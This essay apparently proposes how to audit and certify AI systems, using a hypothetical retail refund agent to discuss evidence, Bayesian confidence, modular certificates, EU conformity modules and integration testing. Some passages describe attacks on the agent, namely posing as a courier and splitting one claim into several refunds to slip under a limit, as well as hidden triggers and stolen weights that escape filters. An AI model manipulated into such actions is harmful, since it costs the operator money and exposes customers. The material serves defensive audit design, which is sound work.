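Six companies are due to have outside auditors well before Illinois requires them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control in the agreement of 29 September: a company's own staff monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives all their reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

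The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed that by 31 December 2026 they will hire an external auditor, form the internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board committee meeting on compliance by the same date.

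The auditors may therefore start up to a month before the standards for their audit exist. That needn't do harm if they spend January learning how the company works. It would be worse if an auditor helped write the standards and then assessed the company against them, which is the kind of conflict Desai warns about. The accord doesn't forbid this. It also doesn't specify the auditor's qualifications, the access the company must give, the evidence the auditor needs or when the audit must end, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for two weeks of interviews.

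The commitments are voluntary. Trump called them morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The layered structure is still a good one, because it lets the auditor report to someone other than the managers whose controls it criticises. The auditor's independence will depend on the contracts, especially on who can dismiss the auditor and whether it may publish a disagreement.

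### What companies do with the findings

An audit that finds a serious fault does little good if the developer doesn't fix it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, looked for evidence of what companies had done about outsiders' findings. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026, written by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and extracted 1,120 separate findings.

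Most findings didn't call for any action. The researchers kept 211 that reported a possible safety hazard, judged by the developers' own published frameworks, in an identifiable model or company. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For each, they then looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly attributed to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access.

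The researchers found none for 154 of the 179 (86%). They documented some policy uptake by governments for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The 86% may include risks that companies addressed. A developer that quietly retrained its model after reading a report would count as not responding, and so would one that announced a new filter without crediting the people who found the flaw. The remaining 25 findings are therefore a minimum for how often companies acted. Companies may have good reasons for silence, since explaining a fix can help attackers find its limits. But outsiders can't tell a quiet repair from no repair, so the next evaluator may waste time investigating a fault that the company has already fixed.

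Most of these evaluators couldn't require developers to respond, so the figures don't predict how a developer will treat an auditor who can withhold a certificate. They suggest that publishing a finding isn't enough by itself. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the repairs.

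Existing regimes differ in what happens after an audit finds problems. In the EU, a notified body can refuse or withdraw its certificate, which keeps the product off the market until the provider fixes it. The White House accord makes a committee of the company's own board responsible for following up. In Illinois, an auditor that finds material deviations includes recommendations in its report, but the Act doesn't require the developer to adopt them or to explain publicly why it hasn't.

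## Which requirements need documents, which need tests, and which need both?

Auditors can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001 from records and interviews alone, while AIUC-1 also requires tests of the AI agent. Neither approach suits all five of the retailer's requirements. Auditors can't tell from tests of the refund agent whether staff told customers about a data leak, or from a well-written refund policy how often the agent breaks it.

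### How to choose evidence

The designer of a scheme can judge whether evidence is worth collecting by asking how much more often a compliant system would produce it than a non-compliant one. Nearly every retailer has a written refund policy, including those whose agents ignore it, so having a policy is almost no evidence that improper refunds are rare. A random sample of 3,000 refunds with no improper ones is much better evidence, because an agent that often broke policy would rarely produce such a sample.

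In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) apply the same principle to safety arguments about engineered systems. They compare how likely the evidence would be if a claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, an idea that goes back to Turing and Good's wartime codebreaking. In one of their examples, a team thoroughly validated its method for judging whether test results are correct on the previous version of a system, but the requirements have since changed. The method would have done well on the old version whether or not it can handle the new requirements, so its past success is no evidence that it can.

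Suppose an auditor is 80% confident at the outset that the refund agent meets a requirement. A document review would pass 95% of compliant systems and 60% of non-compliant ones, while a behavioural test would pass 90% and 15%. These figures are invented. If the agent passes the document review, the auditor's confidence rises to 86%:

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 0.86

If it passes the test instead, confidence rises to 96%:

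(0.80 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.15) = 0.96

If it passes both, and the errors of the two checks are independent, confidence rises to 97%:

(0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90) / (0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

The test is stronger evidence because a compliant system is six times as likely as a non-compliant one to pass it, but only about 1.6 times as likely to pass the document review. An auditor would need about four independent document reviews to learn as much as from one test.

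A failed document review, however, is almost as informative as a failed test. It lowers the auditor's confidence to 33%, compared with 32% after a failed test, because compliant systems seldom fail either check. The auditor can therefore read the documents first, which is usually cheaper, and stop if they are bad, although good documents alone don't justify a certificate.

Nobody knows these percentages for real audits. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against numerical estimates in most cases and accept ratings such as low, medium and high. Their later report, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), does give a way to calculate confidence in a whole argument. But rough ratings are enough to reject evidence that a failing company could supply as easily as a sound one.

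### When two checks share a mistake

The 97% figure is too high if the document review and the test tend to miss the same faults. Suppose the retailer's definition of "improper" leaves out refunds paid twice for the same parcel. The document reviewer confirms that staff follow the definition, and whoever grades the test uses it too, so both miss every double payment.

In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analyse a similar case, in which one argument relies on proof that software matches its specification and another relies on testing. If the specification is wrong, the standard for judging the test results is probably wrong too, so a reason to doubt one argument is also a reason to doubt the other.

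In the worked case, 9% of non-compliant systems would pass both checks if the errors were independent. The share would be 15% if every non-compliant system that passed the test also passed the document review. The auditor's confidence that a system complies would then be 95.8% after it passed both checks, slightly below the 96% after the test alone, because the document review would reject 5% of compliant systems but none of the non-compliant ones that had passed the test.

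Littlewood and Wright found that in their model, too, extra favourable evidence could lower confidence. In a more encouraging example, a second argument cut the remaining doubt to a third of what it had been. They don't say how often favourable evidence lowers confidence when real experts judge real systems.

Bloomfield and Littlewood explain in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004) that two independent arguments, each giving 90% confidence, would together give 99%, though they think such independence is unlikely in practice. They also show why more of the same evidence eventually stops helping. If a system handles 4,603 randomly chosen demands without a failure, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000. But if the assessor is only 99% sure that the test conditions match real use, the remaining doubt roughly doubles,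 from 1% to 2%. They cautiously assume that the claim is false whenever the test conditions are unrealistic, so no amount of further testing can bring the doubt below 1%. Once testing approaches that limit, an auditor should spend money on checking the conditions instead.

Audits that rely on AI are especially prone to shared mistakes. *SCAFFOLD* (2026), a paper on reusable skills for AI agents, warns that if one model writes a skill, infers its purpose, generates the examples and judges them, one misunderstanding can produce several favourable assessments. Using different models may help, but *SCAFFOLD* treats their independence as something to test. For the refund agent, an auditor could define "improper" by the terms customers accepted instead of the staff handbook.

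When pieces of evidence depend on one another, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) recommends averaging them instead of adding them. This is a sensible precaution for a scheme that can't measure the dependence, because it stops a developer from turning one fact into strong evidence by documenting it five times.

### Evidence for the refund agent

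The table applies the rule to the retailer's five requirements.

| Requirement | Main evidence | Minimum evidence | Stronger evidence | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few improper refunds | Both | A checked definition of "improper"; a random sample of refunds large enough for the limit | New test conversations as well, with the results compared with real refunds | More improper refunds than the pass mark allows |
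| Resistance to manipulation | Tests | Skilled testers attack the finished agent with current methods for a set number of hours | The same attacks with filters off and deeper access to the supplier's model | An attack that makes the agent, with its filters on, exceed its permissions |
| Protection of personal data | Both | Database permissions; attempts to obtain another customer's data | Proof that the database releases only the logged-in customer's records; a search of real conversations for leaks | Any disclosure to the wrong person |
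| Handover to a human | Both | Test conversations, including indirect requests; staff rotas | Unannounced tests at night and at weekends | Too many missed handovers, or hours with nobody on duty |
| A working incident process | Documents | The procedure; a random sample of incident files from the whole period; interviews | Bank complaints traced to the incident log; an unannounced drill | Incidents missing from the log, or affected customers whom nobody told |

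Inspecting a system sometimes provides stronger evidence than testing it. If a database gives an AI agent only the logged-in customer's records, the agent has no other customer's address to reveal, however someone asks. Inspecting that setting could give the auditor more assurance than thousands of test conversations without a leak. The auditor still needs some tests, because an engineer may have misread the setting, or the agent may get data from another source.

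The handover requirement needs both tests and documents. An auditor can test whether the agent recognises that a customer wants a person, and check the rotas to see whether a person is there. Auditing the incident process depends mainly on records, but the auditor can also test the staff. With a director's permission, the auditor could report a fictitious data leak on a Saturday and see who responds.

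Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) also combine the two kinds of evidence in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. Their assessors interview the people who commission, build, use and are affected by a system, and analyse its data, models and test results. The researchers tried the method on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. They describe evidence about processes and outcomes as "complementary but incomplete", and don't claim to have shown that good processes cause good outcomes. A scheme that accepted good processes in place of outcome tests would rely on a link that their study did not test.

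BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* says that, for AIUC-1, BSI audits the company's governance, policies and operational controls alongside the adversarial tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, says that most organisations take about four to eight weeks and typically start with their highest-risk agents. It also says that the AIUC team first looks for gaps and then helps the company fix them. This should improve the agent, but a misunderstanding then could end up in both the company's policies and the tests, so a later assessor should look at the requirements afresh.

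High confidence in each requirement doesn't guarantee high confidence in the whole certificate. If an auditor is 97% confident about each of the five requirements, and the doubts are independent, the chance that the agent meets all of them is only about 86%. To be 95% confident overall, the auditor would need to be about 99% confident about each. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in part of an argument that a model couldn't help cyberattackers. For 95% confidence in the overall claim, they needed 99.3% confidence in each of that part's seven components. They doubt that assessors could be that confident when the components include judgements about the future.

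### An emotion-recognition system certified by its own builders

In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) took one system through a complete assessment and reported what they found by reading documents and by testing. They used a catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer. It works like a long questionnaire and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection.

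The system came from RIOT, an art installation in which software uses a webcam to classify the viewer's facial expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the film changes accordingly. In their first attempt, described in *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, the researchers worked mainly from existing documents. They found the catalogue well structured but cumbersome and slow to use. Nobody was maintaining the software any more, so they could list its faults but not fix them. For the 2026 study, they built a close copy, assessed it, improved it and reassessed it.

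The existing documents reported how often the software chose the right emotion. The copy did so 53.88% of the time, about twice as often as guessing would. These accuracy figures could not show how confident the copy was in its answers. In further tests, the researchers found that it gave its chosen answer a probability of only about 27%, when assigning equal probability to all four options would give each 25%. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probabilities, was 1.38, close to the maximum of about 1.39 for four options.

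Reading the documents exposed a different fault. The catalogue's questions about fairness required accuracy figures for different groups, but the original data didn't record anyone's sex, race or age. The researchers used other software to add these labels and found that most of the faces were white. They then added a third set of photographs and simulated head coverings and poor lighting. They also replaced a model of about 1,700 parameters with one of more than 300,000.

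| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Confidence in the chosen answer | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy for women and men | Not measured | 69.78% and 66.22% |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 percentage points |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | Not measured | 45.61% |

The researchers measured accuracy before and after on different photographs, which may explain part of the improvement. The rise in confidence is by itself weak evidence of reliability, because a poor model can also be confident. If 78.7% is the average confidence over all answers, the new model is overconfident, because it is right only 68% of the time. An auditor should check whether answers given with 80% confidence are correct about 80% of the time.

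The builders concluded that the new system met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. Their pass mark for accuracy was 60%; at 70%, the system would have failed. They called the gaps between groups acceptable without giving a numerical limit. Accuracy for people aged 70 and over was more than 22 points lower than for everyone else. The builders left this gap because they couldn't find more photographs of older people, who weren't the installation's main audience. They said other uses would require a fix before certification. An independent assessor might have accepted that reasoning for an art installation, but would probably have insisted that the certificate state this limitation for older people.

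The study also covered only two of the six dimensions. Others carried a similar level of risk, but there wasn't time to examine them. Software guessed the group labels, so its mistakes could affect the fairness results. The catalogue isn't an official EU standard, so passing it doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act. The study is stronger evidence that the catalogue helps developers find faults than that the finished system deserves a certificate.

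### Fixed tests or flexible methods

Autischer and colleagues could choose their own pass mark, which gave them a lot of influence over the result. A scheme could prevent this by prescribing the test, the metric and the pass mark. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues recommended against prescribing these for robustness, meaning a system's ability to keep behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change.

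The researchers reviewed 2,890 records, kept 74 studies, and derived 43 requirements for robustness audits. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. The practitioners agreed in about 81% of the ratings, and 41 of the 43 requirements met the study's threshold for strong support. The researchers added a 44th after two respondents pointed out that the list didn't properly cover components from outside suppliers. Under this requirement, the refund agent's auditor would have to state how a lack of access to the supplier's model limits the conclusion.

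They advise certification bodies to set fixed rules for how a developer must substantiate a claim. A certification scheme would define its terms and specify how to state a claim, the minimum evidence required, how to disclose limits on access, what auditors must know, and when to reassess. Auditors would choose tests and thresholds to suit the system and its risks, but would have to justify their choices.

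Most respondents (83%) also wanted standard metrics, but 11% disagreed, the highest share for any of the 43 requirements. Several respondents asked for a balance between common standards and flexibility, and one warned against rules that would hold back new test methods. The survey provides little evidence on which balance works best. Four in ten respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing robustness, and more than half were under 25. Nobody has yet tried the list of requirements in a real audit or checked whether two auditors using it would reach the same conclusion.

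The case for fixed tests is stronger than this advice suggests. If one retailer's agent is tested with polite customers and another's with professional fraudsters, identical certificates mean very different things. Kim and colleagues list comparability between systems among the main benefits of a standard assessment. Fixed tests are also harder to negotiate. A developer that can influence the method will prefer one that its system passes, and can usually find a respectable reason for it. An auditor who hopes to be rehired has an incentive to agree.

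Fixed tests have serious faults too, because developers can prepare for known questions and attack methods soon become outdated. But a scheme can fix the procedure and let the questions vary, just as a driving test holds every candidate to the same standard while the examiner chooses the route. A scheme could set the limit on improper refunds, the confidence level and the sampling method for every retailer, while each auditor draws new cases.

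How much freedom auditors should have to choose their test methods depends on the requirement, but the developer should never make that choice. An improper refund is much the same in any shop, so there is little reason for auditors to count them differently. Auditors need more freedom when they test resistance to manipulation, because attacks change quickly. The scheme could set a minimum number of hours and the kinds of attack to cover, and let the auditor choose the techniques.

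### The minimum evidence file

A scheme can demand the same file for every requirement, even when methods differ. Owotogbe and colleagues want audit reports to cover most of the items below, and *SCAFFOLD* adds that evaluators should disclose who they are and where their standard for a correct answer came from. The example is a refund-agent test that allows up to six improper refunds in 12,000.

| Item | What the file must contain | Example |
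|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that evidence could prove false | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 refunds are improper, with 95% confidence |
| Scope | The uses and conditions covered, and those left out | British shop, all year; business customers excluded |
| System version | The model, prompt, filters, tools and settings | The supplier's version name, and hashes of the retailer's own files |
| Method | The sampling, pass mark and grading rules, when the auditor fixed them, and who did the work | 12,000 refunds drawn at random; two people graded each one |
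| Raw results | Every case and verdict, including abandoned or repeated tests | 12,000 transcripts, with four refunds that both graders called improper |
| Access limits | What the auditor asked for and didn't get, and how this affects the conclusion | No access to the model's weights, so no check for hidden triggers |
| Unresolved findings | Disagreements, unexplained results and faults not yet fixed | The graders disagreed about three more refunds |

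The file should be complete enough for a second auditor to regrade the cases and recalculate the result. For documentary requirements, the raw results would be the sampled incident files and interview notes. Some of this material will contain personal data or trade secrets, so the certifier may have to keep it confidential, but a developer's summary isn't an adequate substitute.

In the example, the agent passes with four improper refunds. If all three disputed refunds were also improper, the total would be seven and the agent would fail. A reader who saw only "four improper refunds, passed" wouldn't know that the certificate depended on how someone settled those three cases.

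## How can a certificate be divided into modules?

A modular scheme splits the certificate into parts that different auditors can assess and renew separately. If one audit covered all five of the refund agent's requirements, with one result and one expiry date, the auditor would need to be good at both attacking chatbots and checking incident files. Loosening one filter would also put the whole certificate in doubt.

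### What a module contains

A module has seven parts. The example is the refund agent's module on resistance to manipulation.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Requirements | No customer gets the agent to act outside its permissions |
| Object | The finished agent in the British shop, with its filters on |
| Evidence | Transcripts of 80 hours of attacks with current methods |
| Assurance level | Full access to the retailer's prompt and filters, black-box access to the model |
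| Qualified auditor | A testing laboratory whose staff have found planted weaknesses in similar agents |
| Validity period | Six months, or until a material change |
| Dependencies | The supplier's module on the model; the module that confirms which version is in use |

*Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, lists products, processes, data, designs, claims, people and organisations as possible objects of assessment, alone or in combination. It also pairs each kind of assessment with its own standard for assessors, so a laboratory accredited to test software isn't automatically qualified to certify a management system.

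Scheme designers can easily forget that modules depend on one another. The manipulation result assumes that the supplier's model has no hidden trigger, an assumption the retailer's auditor can't check. If the supplier's module lapses, the certifier has to know which other modules relied on it. A retailer can also lose its supplier. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, describe how Belo, an Argentine financial start-up, lost its access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A retailer in that position might switch to a backup model overnight, and none of its modules would cover the new model.

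Dividing the certificate has three main benefits. Specialists can assess the parts they know. The retailer can renew one module alone, so a change to the staff rota reopens only the handover module. And every company that builds on a purchased model can reuse a finding about it. Take a hypothetical case in which 200 retailers use the same model, and examining it properly takes 60 working days. If every retailer's auditor repeated the examination, the work would take 12,000 days. If it were done once, and each retailer's auditor spent two days confirming that the finding applied to their client, the work would take 460 days. However, a mistake in the shared examination would affect all 200 certificates.

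A scheme can also introduce modules as audit methods mature. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022) scored how well auditors could assess qualities such as security and traceability in each phase of an AI system's life. Traceability and risk management scored highest, while security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. The scores were rough estimates based on experience and intuition, and they are now four years old. But a scheme that offered only its most mature modules would still lean towards record-keeping, and its early certificates would provide little evidence about attacks.

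### The EU's catalogue of modules

The European Parliament and Council's *Decision No 768/2008/EC* (2008) gives lawmakers a "menu of modules" for checking products, from lifts to gas boilers. These modules are ways of assessing a product, and each covers its design, its production or both. There are eight, and several have variants:

| Module | What happens |
|---|---|
| A | The manufacturer documents the product, controls production and declares that it complies |
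| B | A notified body examines the design, often with specimens |
| C | The manufacturer declares that its products match the design approved under B |
| D and E | A notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system for production (D) or for final inspection (E) |
| F | A notified body checks the products, either every one or a statistical sample |
| G | A notified body examines each individual product |
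| H | A notified body approves and monitors the quality system for both design and production; variant H1 adds an examination of the design |

Lawmakers choose which modules a law allows. They must consider the type of product, the nature of its risks and whether a module would be too burdensome for those risks. The manufacturer then picks from these modules. The European Commission's *Introduction to Conformity Assessment and Conformity Assessment Procedures* (2009) explains that a complete procedure must cover both design and production, so it consists of either one module that covers both or Module B followed by a production module.

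Take a factory robot that uses machine learning to decide when to stop for a nearby worker. According to Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, the EU's new Machinery Regulation gives manufacturers of such machines three options: B followed by C, G alone, or H alone. With the first, the assessment goes like this:

1. The manufacturer applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it hasn't made the same application to another.
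2. The notified body studies the technical documentation and tests specimens of the robot.
3. If the design complies, the body issues a certificate with any conditions. If it refuses, it must give detailed reasons and inform the other notified bodies.
4. The manufacturer makes sure that each robot matches the approved design and signs a declaration.
5. The manufacturer reports any change that might affect compliance, and the body must approve it. The body also has to watch for technical developments that make the approved design out of date.

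The first and third steps make it harder to shop around for a lenient assessor. The fourth step would work differently for software. The thousandth robot may differ from the first because a machine tool has worn down, but copies of a program stay identical until someone updates them or changes a setting. An AI scheme would therefore need to check for changes after release more than for copying faults.

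The AI Act borrowed from this catalogue. Its route through a notified body largely mirrors Module H1, according to Jacobs and colleagues. For AI inside products that other EU laws already cover, such as toys and lifts, the Act mostly uses the modules those laws prescribe.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at Germany's national accreditation body, criticise the second kind of borrowing. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the law on the product already requires an outside assessment. Lawmakers mostly wrote those laws without AI in mind, so a product can stay in a low-risk class even if adding AI makes it more dangerous. Most custom-made medical devices need no outside assessment, so software built to guide one patient's treatment could fall outside the Act's high-risk rules even if its errors could be fatal.

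Jacobs and colleagues also object that many of the borrowed procedures don't examine the manufacturer's quality system. If a manufacturer uses Modules B and C, a notified body sees the design but doesn't monitor how the company handles a system that gets worse after sale. A 2025 proposal to amend the Act would have required a check of the quality system but removed the Act's own provisions on testing the AI. A company using Module H could then have passed without any outsider examining the AI system. They conclude that assessors need to examine both the quality system and the AI system.

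That criticism is convincing, and it applies to voluntary schemes too. A certificate for the refund agent should include at least one module about the agent and one about the people who run it, whichever other modules the retailer chooses.

### Common Criteria and products built from certified parts

The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products, separates what a product must do from how thoroughly evaluators must examine it. An evaluation starts with a protection profile, a reusable list of security requirements for one kind of product, such as firewalls. The profile also states which threats the product should resist and what the profile assumes about the product's surroundings. The vendor then writes a security target, which states the claims for its own product and may adopt a profile's requirements. A licensed laboratory tests those claims,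 and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

Seven Evaluation Assurance Levels have traditionally set the depth of the evaluation. At EAL1, the evaluator mainly tests whether the product works as described. At EAL7, the vendor must also provide a mathematical verification of the design. A higher level means a closer examination, but not necessarily a safer product. Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 for a profile that assumed its users weren't hostile. The evaluators may have done careful work, but anyone who connected the software to the internet needed a different profile. A module for an AI agent should state its requirements and its assurance level, because a thorough audit of weak requirements can look impressive.

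The Common Criteria also has rules for products made of separately evaluated parts. For a bank card, one company makes the chip and another writes the software. The laboratory that evaluates the chip writes a report for whoever builds on it, including conditions the software must meet, such as repeating a sensitive calculation to catch tampering. A second laboratory reuses this work and checks that the software meets the conditions. It then attacks the chip and software together, because the combination may still be insecure.

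A more general method combines two evaluated products when the evaluator knows less about the design of the underlying one. The evaluator checks that the underlying product provides everything the other relies on, tests them together, and looks for weaknesses that the combination creates. Even the highest of the method's three assurance packages only covers attackers with fairly modest skill and resources, roughly the standard for EAL4, so combining two EAL6-certified products this way doesn't produce an EAL6-certified product.

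Like the second laboratory, the refund agent's auditor needs to know the conditions attached to a finding about the supplier's model before using it. If the supplier's auditor tested the model only with a particular input filter switched on, and the retailer has replaced that filter, the finding doesn't apply.

### Must every module pass?

Suppose a scheme awards up to 100 points across the five requirements and issues a certificate at 75. Testers find that anyone posing as a courier can get a refund, so the agent scores nothing for resistance to manipulation. The retailer scores 72, hires a consultant to improve its incident procedures and training records, and applies again.

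| Module | Points available | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident process | 30 | 24 | 29 |
| Few improper refunds | 20 | 17 | 17 |
| Protection of personal data | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Handover to a human | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| Resistance to manipulation | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **72** | **77** |

The retailer now gets its certificate, although the courier trick still works every time. Small changes to the points wouldn't fix this. With a pass mark of 75, an agent can score zero on any module worth 25 points or less and still pass if it does well enough on the others. Summing also encourages companies to look for the easiest points, which will often be in paperwork.

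The simplest alternative is to require a pass in every module. This prevents good paperwork from cancelling out a security failure, but it rejects more compliant systems. If each module wrongly fails a compliant system 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the system has a 77% chance of passing five modules and a 60% chance of passing ten. A scheme can reduce this problem by running larger tests or requiring fewer modules.

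A third approach requires a core and lets companies add optional modules. It suits a scheme that covers both small retailers and frontier developers, but its value depends on who chooses the options. A retailer choosing for itself might add the module on staff training and leave out the one on manipulation. The scheme should instead tie modules to what a system can do, so that any agent with access to money needs the manipulation module and any agent that reads customer records needs the personal data module. EU lawmakers do something similar when they decide which assessment modules each kind of product may use.

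For the refund agent, all five modules belong in the core. Points could still help compare agents that have passed all five, as long as the certificate lists each module's result.

### When safe parts make an unsafe whole

The main objection to modules is that a system can be unsafe even if every part has passed. Suppose the payment software correctly blocks every refund above £200, and the agent correctly refunds damaged items. A customer with a £900 set of garden furniture reports damage to one piece at a time and gets five refunds of £180. One auditor tested the payment limit and another tested how the agent judges single claims. Both found nothing wrong, but nobody tested whether the agent adds up a customer's claims.

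This is one of four kinds of abstraction error, or judging the whole from one part, that Brundage and colleagues describe. They call it non-compositional safety. It can also make a system look worse than it is, because strong controls around a model with worrying abilities may keep the risk low.

Portfolio blindness occurs when the auditor examines only the most visible or best-behaved system. A frontier developer may have dozens of others, including research models, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. At a retailer, the overlooked system could be a staff-only agent with a higher refund limit than the customer-facing one.

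Configuration drift occurs when the model stays the same but its prompt, filters, tools or routing change. If auditors assessed one module in March and another in June, they may have examined two different systems, even if each finding was correct when signed.

The last error is a boundary mismatch in security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its model weights or training systems exposed. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the company's filters, so an audit of only the public service would miss the greater danger. Brundage and colleagues note that at least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen. At the retailer, the customer chat might resist every attack while forty employees share one password for the page where they edit the agent's instructions.

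Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important unit. That is right when the claim being certified is that a frontier developer manages its risks well. A shopper who wants to know whether the refund agent protects her address doesn't need an audit of the whole company. A certificate for that agent can be useful if the certifier states clearly that it covers no other system.

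Aviation has long had separate audits for how parts work together. Davis and colleagues begin their review with the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had updated the aircraft's control software without adequate review, and pilots hadn't been trained to counter its errors. Aircraft auditors have to test for a fault at the level where it arises, so they have to test the whole system for faults that arise at that level.

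To find out whether AI auditors do the same, Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 that treated integration as central. They sorted the audits by whether they dealt with joining parts within one system, a system and its surroundings, or several AI systems. When several AI systems were joined, authors usually assessed the purchased model and the finished product separately. The model's supplier and the company building on it rarely worked together to trace a problem between the model and the product.

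About two thirds of the 58 documents proposed an audit approach instead of applying an existing one. Nearly three quarters relied on internal auditing, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. Technical performance was the most commonly assessed quality, at 69%, and some authors measured only a model while claiming to audit a system. Few documents looked at qualities specific to integration. Six covered compatibility, meaning whether the connections between parts work properly. Five covered completeness, such as whether the audit includes all the settings where people use the system, and four covered who has authority over decisions.

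The review is good evidence that researchers had paid little attention to integration, but weaker evidence about current practice. Its searches mainly covered academic databases and ended in November 2024, before most companies had deployed agents. Davis and colleagues counted what authors set out to assess, but didn't test whether integration audits find more faults.

### The integration module

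A modular scheme can answer much of the objection by adding a module whose object is the assembled system. For the refund agent, its auditor would:

1. List every system at the retailer that can issue refunds, and state on the certificate which ones it covers.
2. Confirm that the other auditors all examined the version now in use.
3. Compare the assumptions behind each module with the findings of the others. If the manipulation module assumes that only two managers can edit the prompt, someone must have checked that.
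4. Test complete tasks on a full copy of the live system, including several claims from one customer, conversations that use more than one tool, and cases that pass from the agent to staff and back.
5. Try to get round the customer chat altogether, for example through the page for editing instructions.

The first, second and fifth steps deal with portfolio blindness, configuration drift and the security mismatch. The third and fourth look for unsafe combinations, and the fourth would probably have exposed the garden-furniture trick.

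The auditor can't test every combination. An agent with six parts (its model, prompt, filters, tools, data sources and routing) has 15 pairs and 20 groups of three, and the order of events can matter too. A sensible auditor starts with the routes by which money or personal data could leave the company, and records which combinations nobody tested.

No company should be able to skip this module, however good its other results are. The companies most likely to ask for an exemption would be those with a certificate for every part, but those certificates don't cover how the parts interact. If the assembled agent fails, the certifier should refuse the certificate even if every other module has passed.

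Under the EU's product rules, an assessment body may choose to offer a single module but must take responsibility for all of it. An AI scheme needs the same rule for each module, and a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the overall conclusion. Brundage and colleagues expect lead auditors of frontier companies to bring in subcontractors with different skills. The lead auditor should carry out or closely supervise the integration module, because otherwise five specialists could each do good work while nobody checks the gaps between their modules.

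If the auditor had to repeat the whole integration module whenever any part changed, the retailer could no longer renew one module cheaply, which is one of the benefits of dividing the certificate. The scheme can limit the extra work by requiring the auditor to repeat only the tests that involve the changed part and to run the full module once a year. A new refund tool would trigger the tests about money, and a new staff rota would trigger those about handover. The auditor then needs to know which parts affect one another, which is often unclear with language models. A change to the prompt can alter how the agent uses every tool, so it should trigger tests of them all.

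## How should audit effort be shared among modules?

An auditor with 30 days for the refund agent can't examine every module thoroughly. Splitting the time equally would give the staff rota as many days as attacks that could cost the retailer a lot of money. Financial auditors face the same problem with large sets of accounts, so they concentrate on areas where a serious error is likely and the company's own checks are weak.

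### The audit risk model

They work this way because of the audit risk model, which multiplies the chance of a failure by the chance that internal controls miss it and by the chance that the auditor misses it too. Auditors can lower only the last, so PCAOB's *AS 1101*, a standard for auditors of US listed companies, requires them to gather more evidence where the accounts are more likely to be wrong. They also can't rely on a company's controls without testing them. If the retailer says that a supervisor rechecks refunds, the auditor has to assume that her checks catch nothing until tests show otherwise.

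Under a related standard, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the auditor first decides how much overall risk to accept, then divides it by the other factors to find the largest acceptable chance of missing a failure. The table shows this calculation for three of the refund agent's modules, with invented figures and an accepted overall risk of 5% for each.

| Module | Chance of failure | Chance that controls miss it | Acceptable chance that the auditor misses it |
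|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to manipulation | 50% | 80% | 12.5% |
| Few improper refunds | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Handover to a human | 10% | 50% | 100% |

For manipulation, the auditor needs a detection probability of at least 87.5%. For handover, the risk is already down to 5% before the audit, so the model requires no testing.

The result also determines how many records to read. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor assumes an error will occur, but the company's controls miss only half of errors and the auditor's other checks miss 30%. The auditor can then accept a 33% chance that a sample of records misses the error. If neither the controls nor the other checks help, the auditor can accept only a 5% chance. For an error that affects 5% of records, the auditor would need to read 22 records in the first case and 59 in the second.

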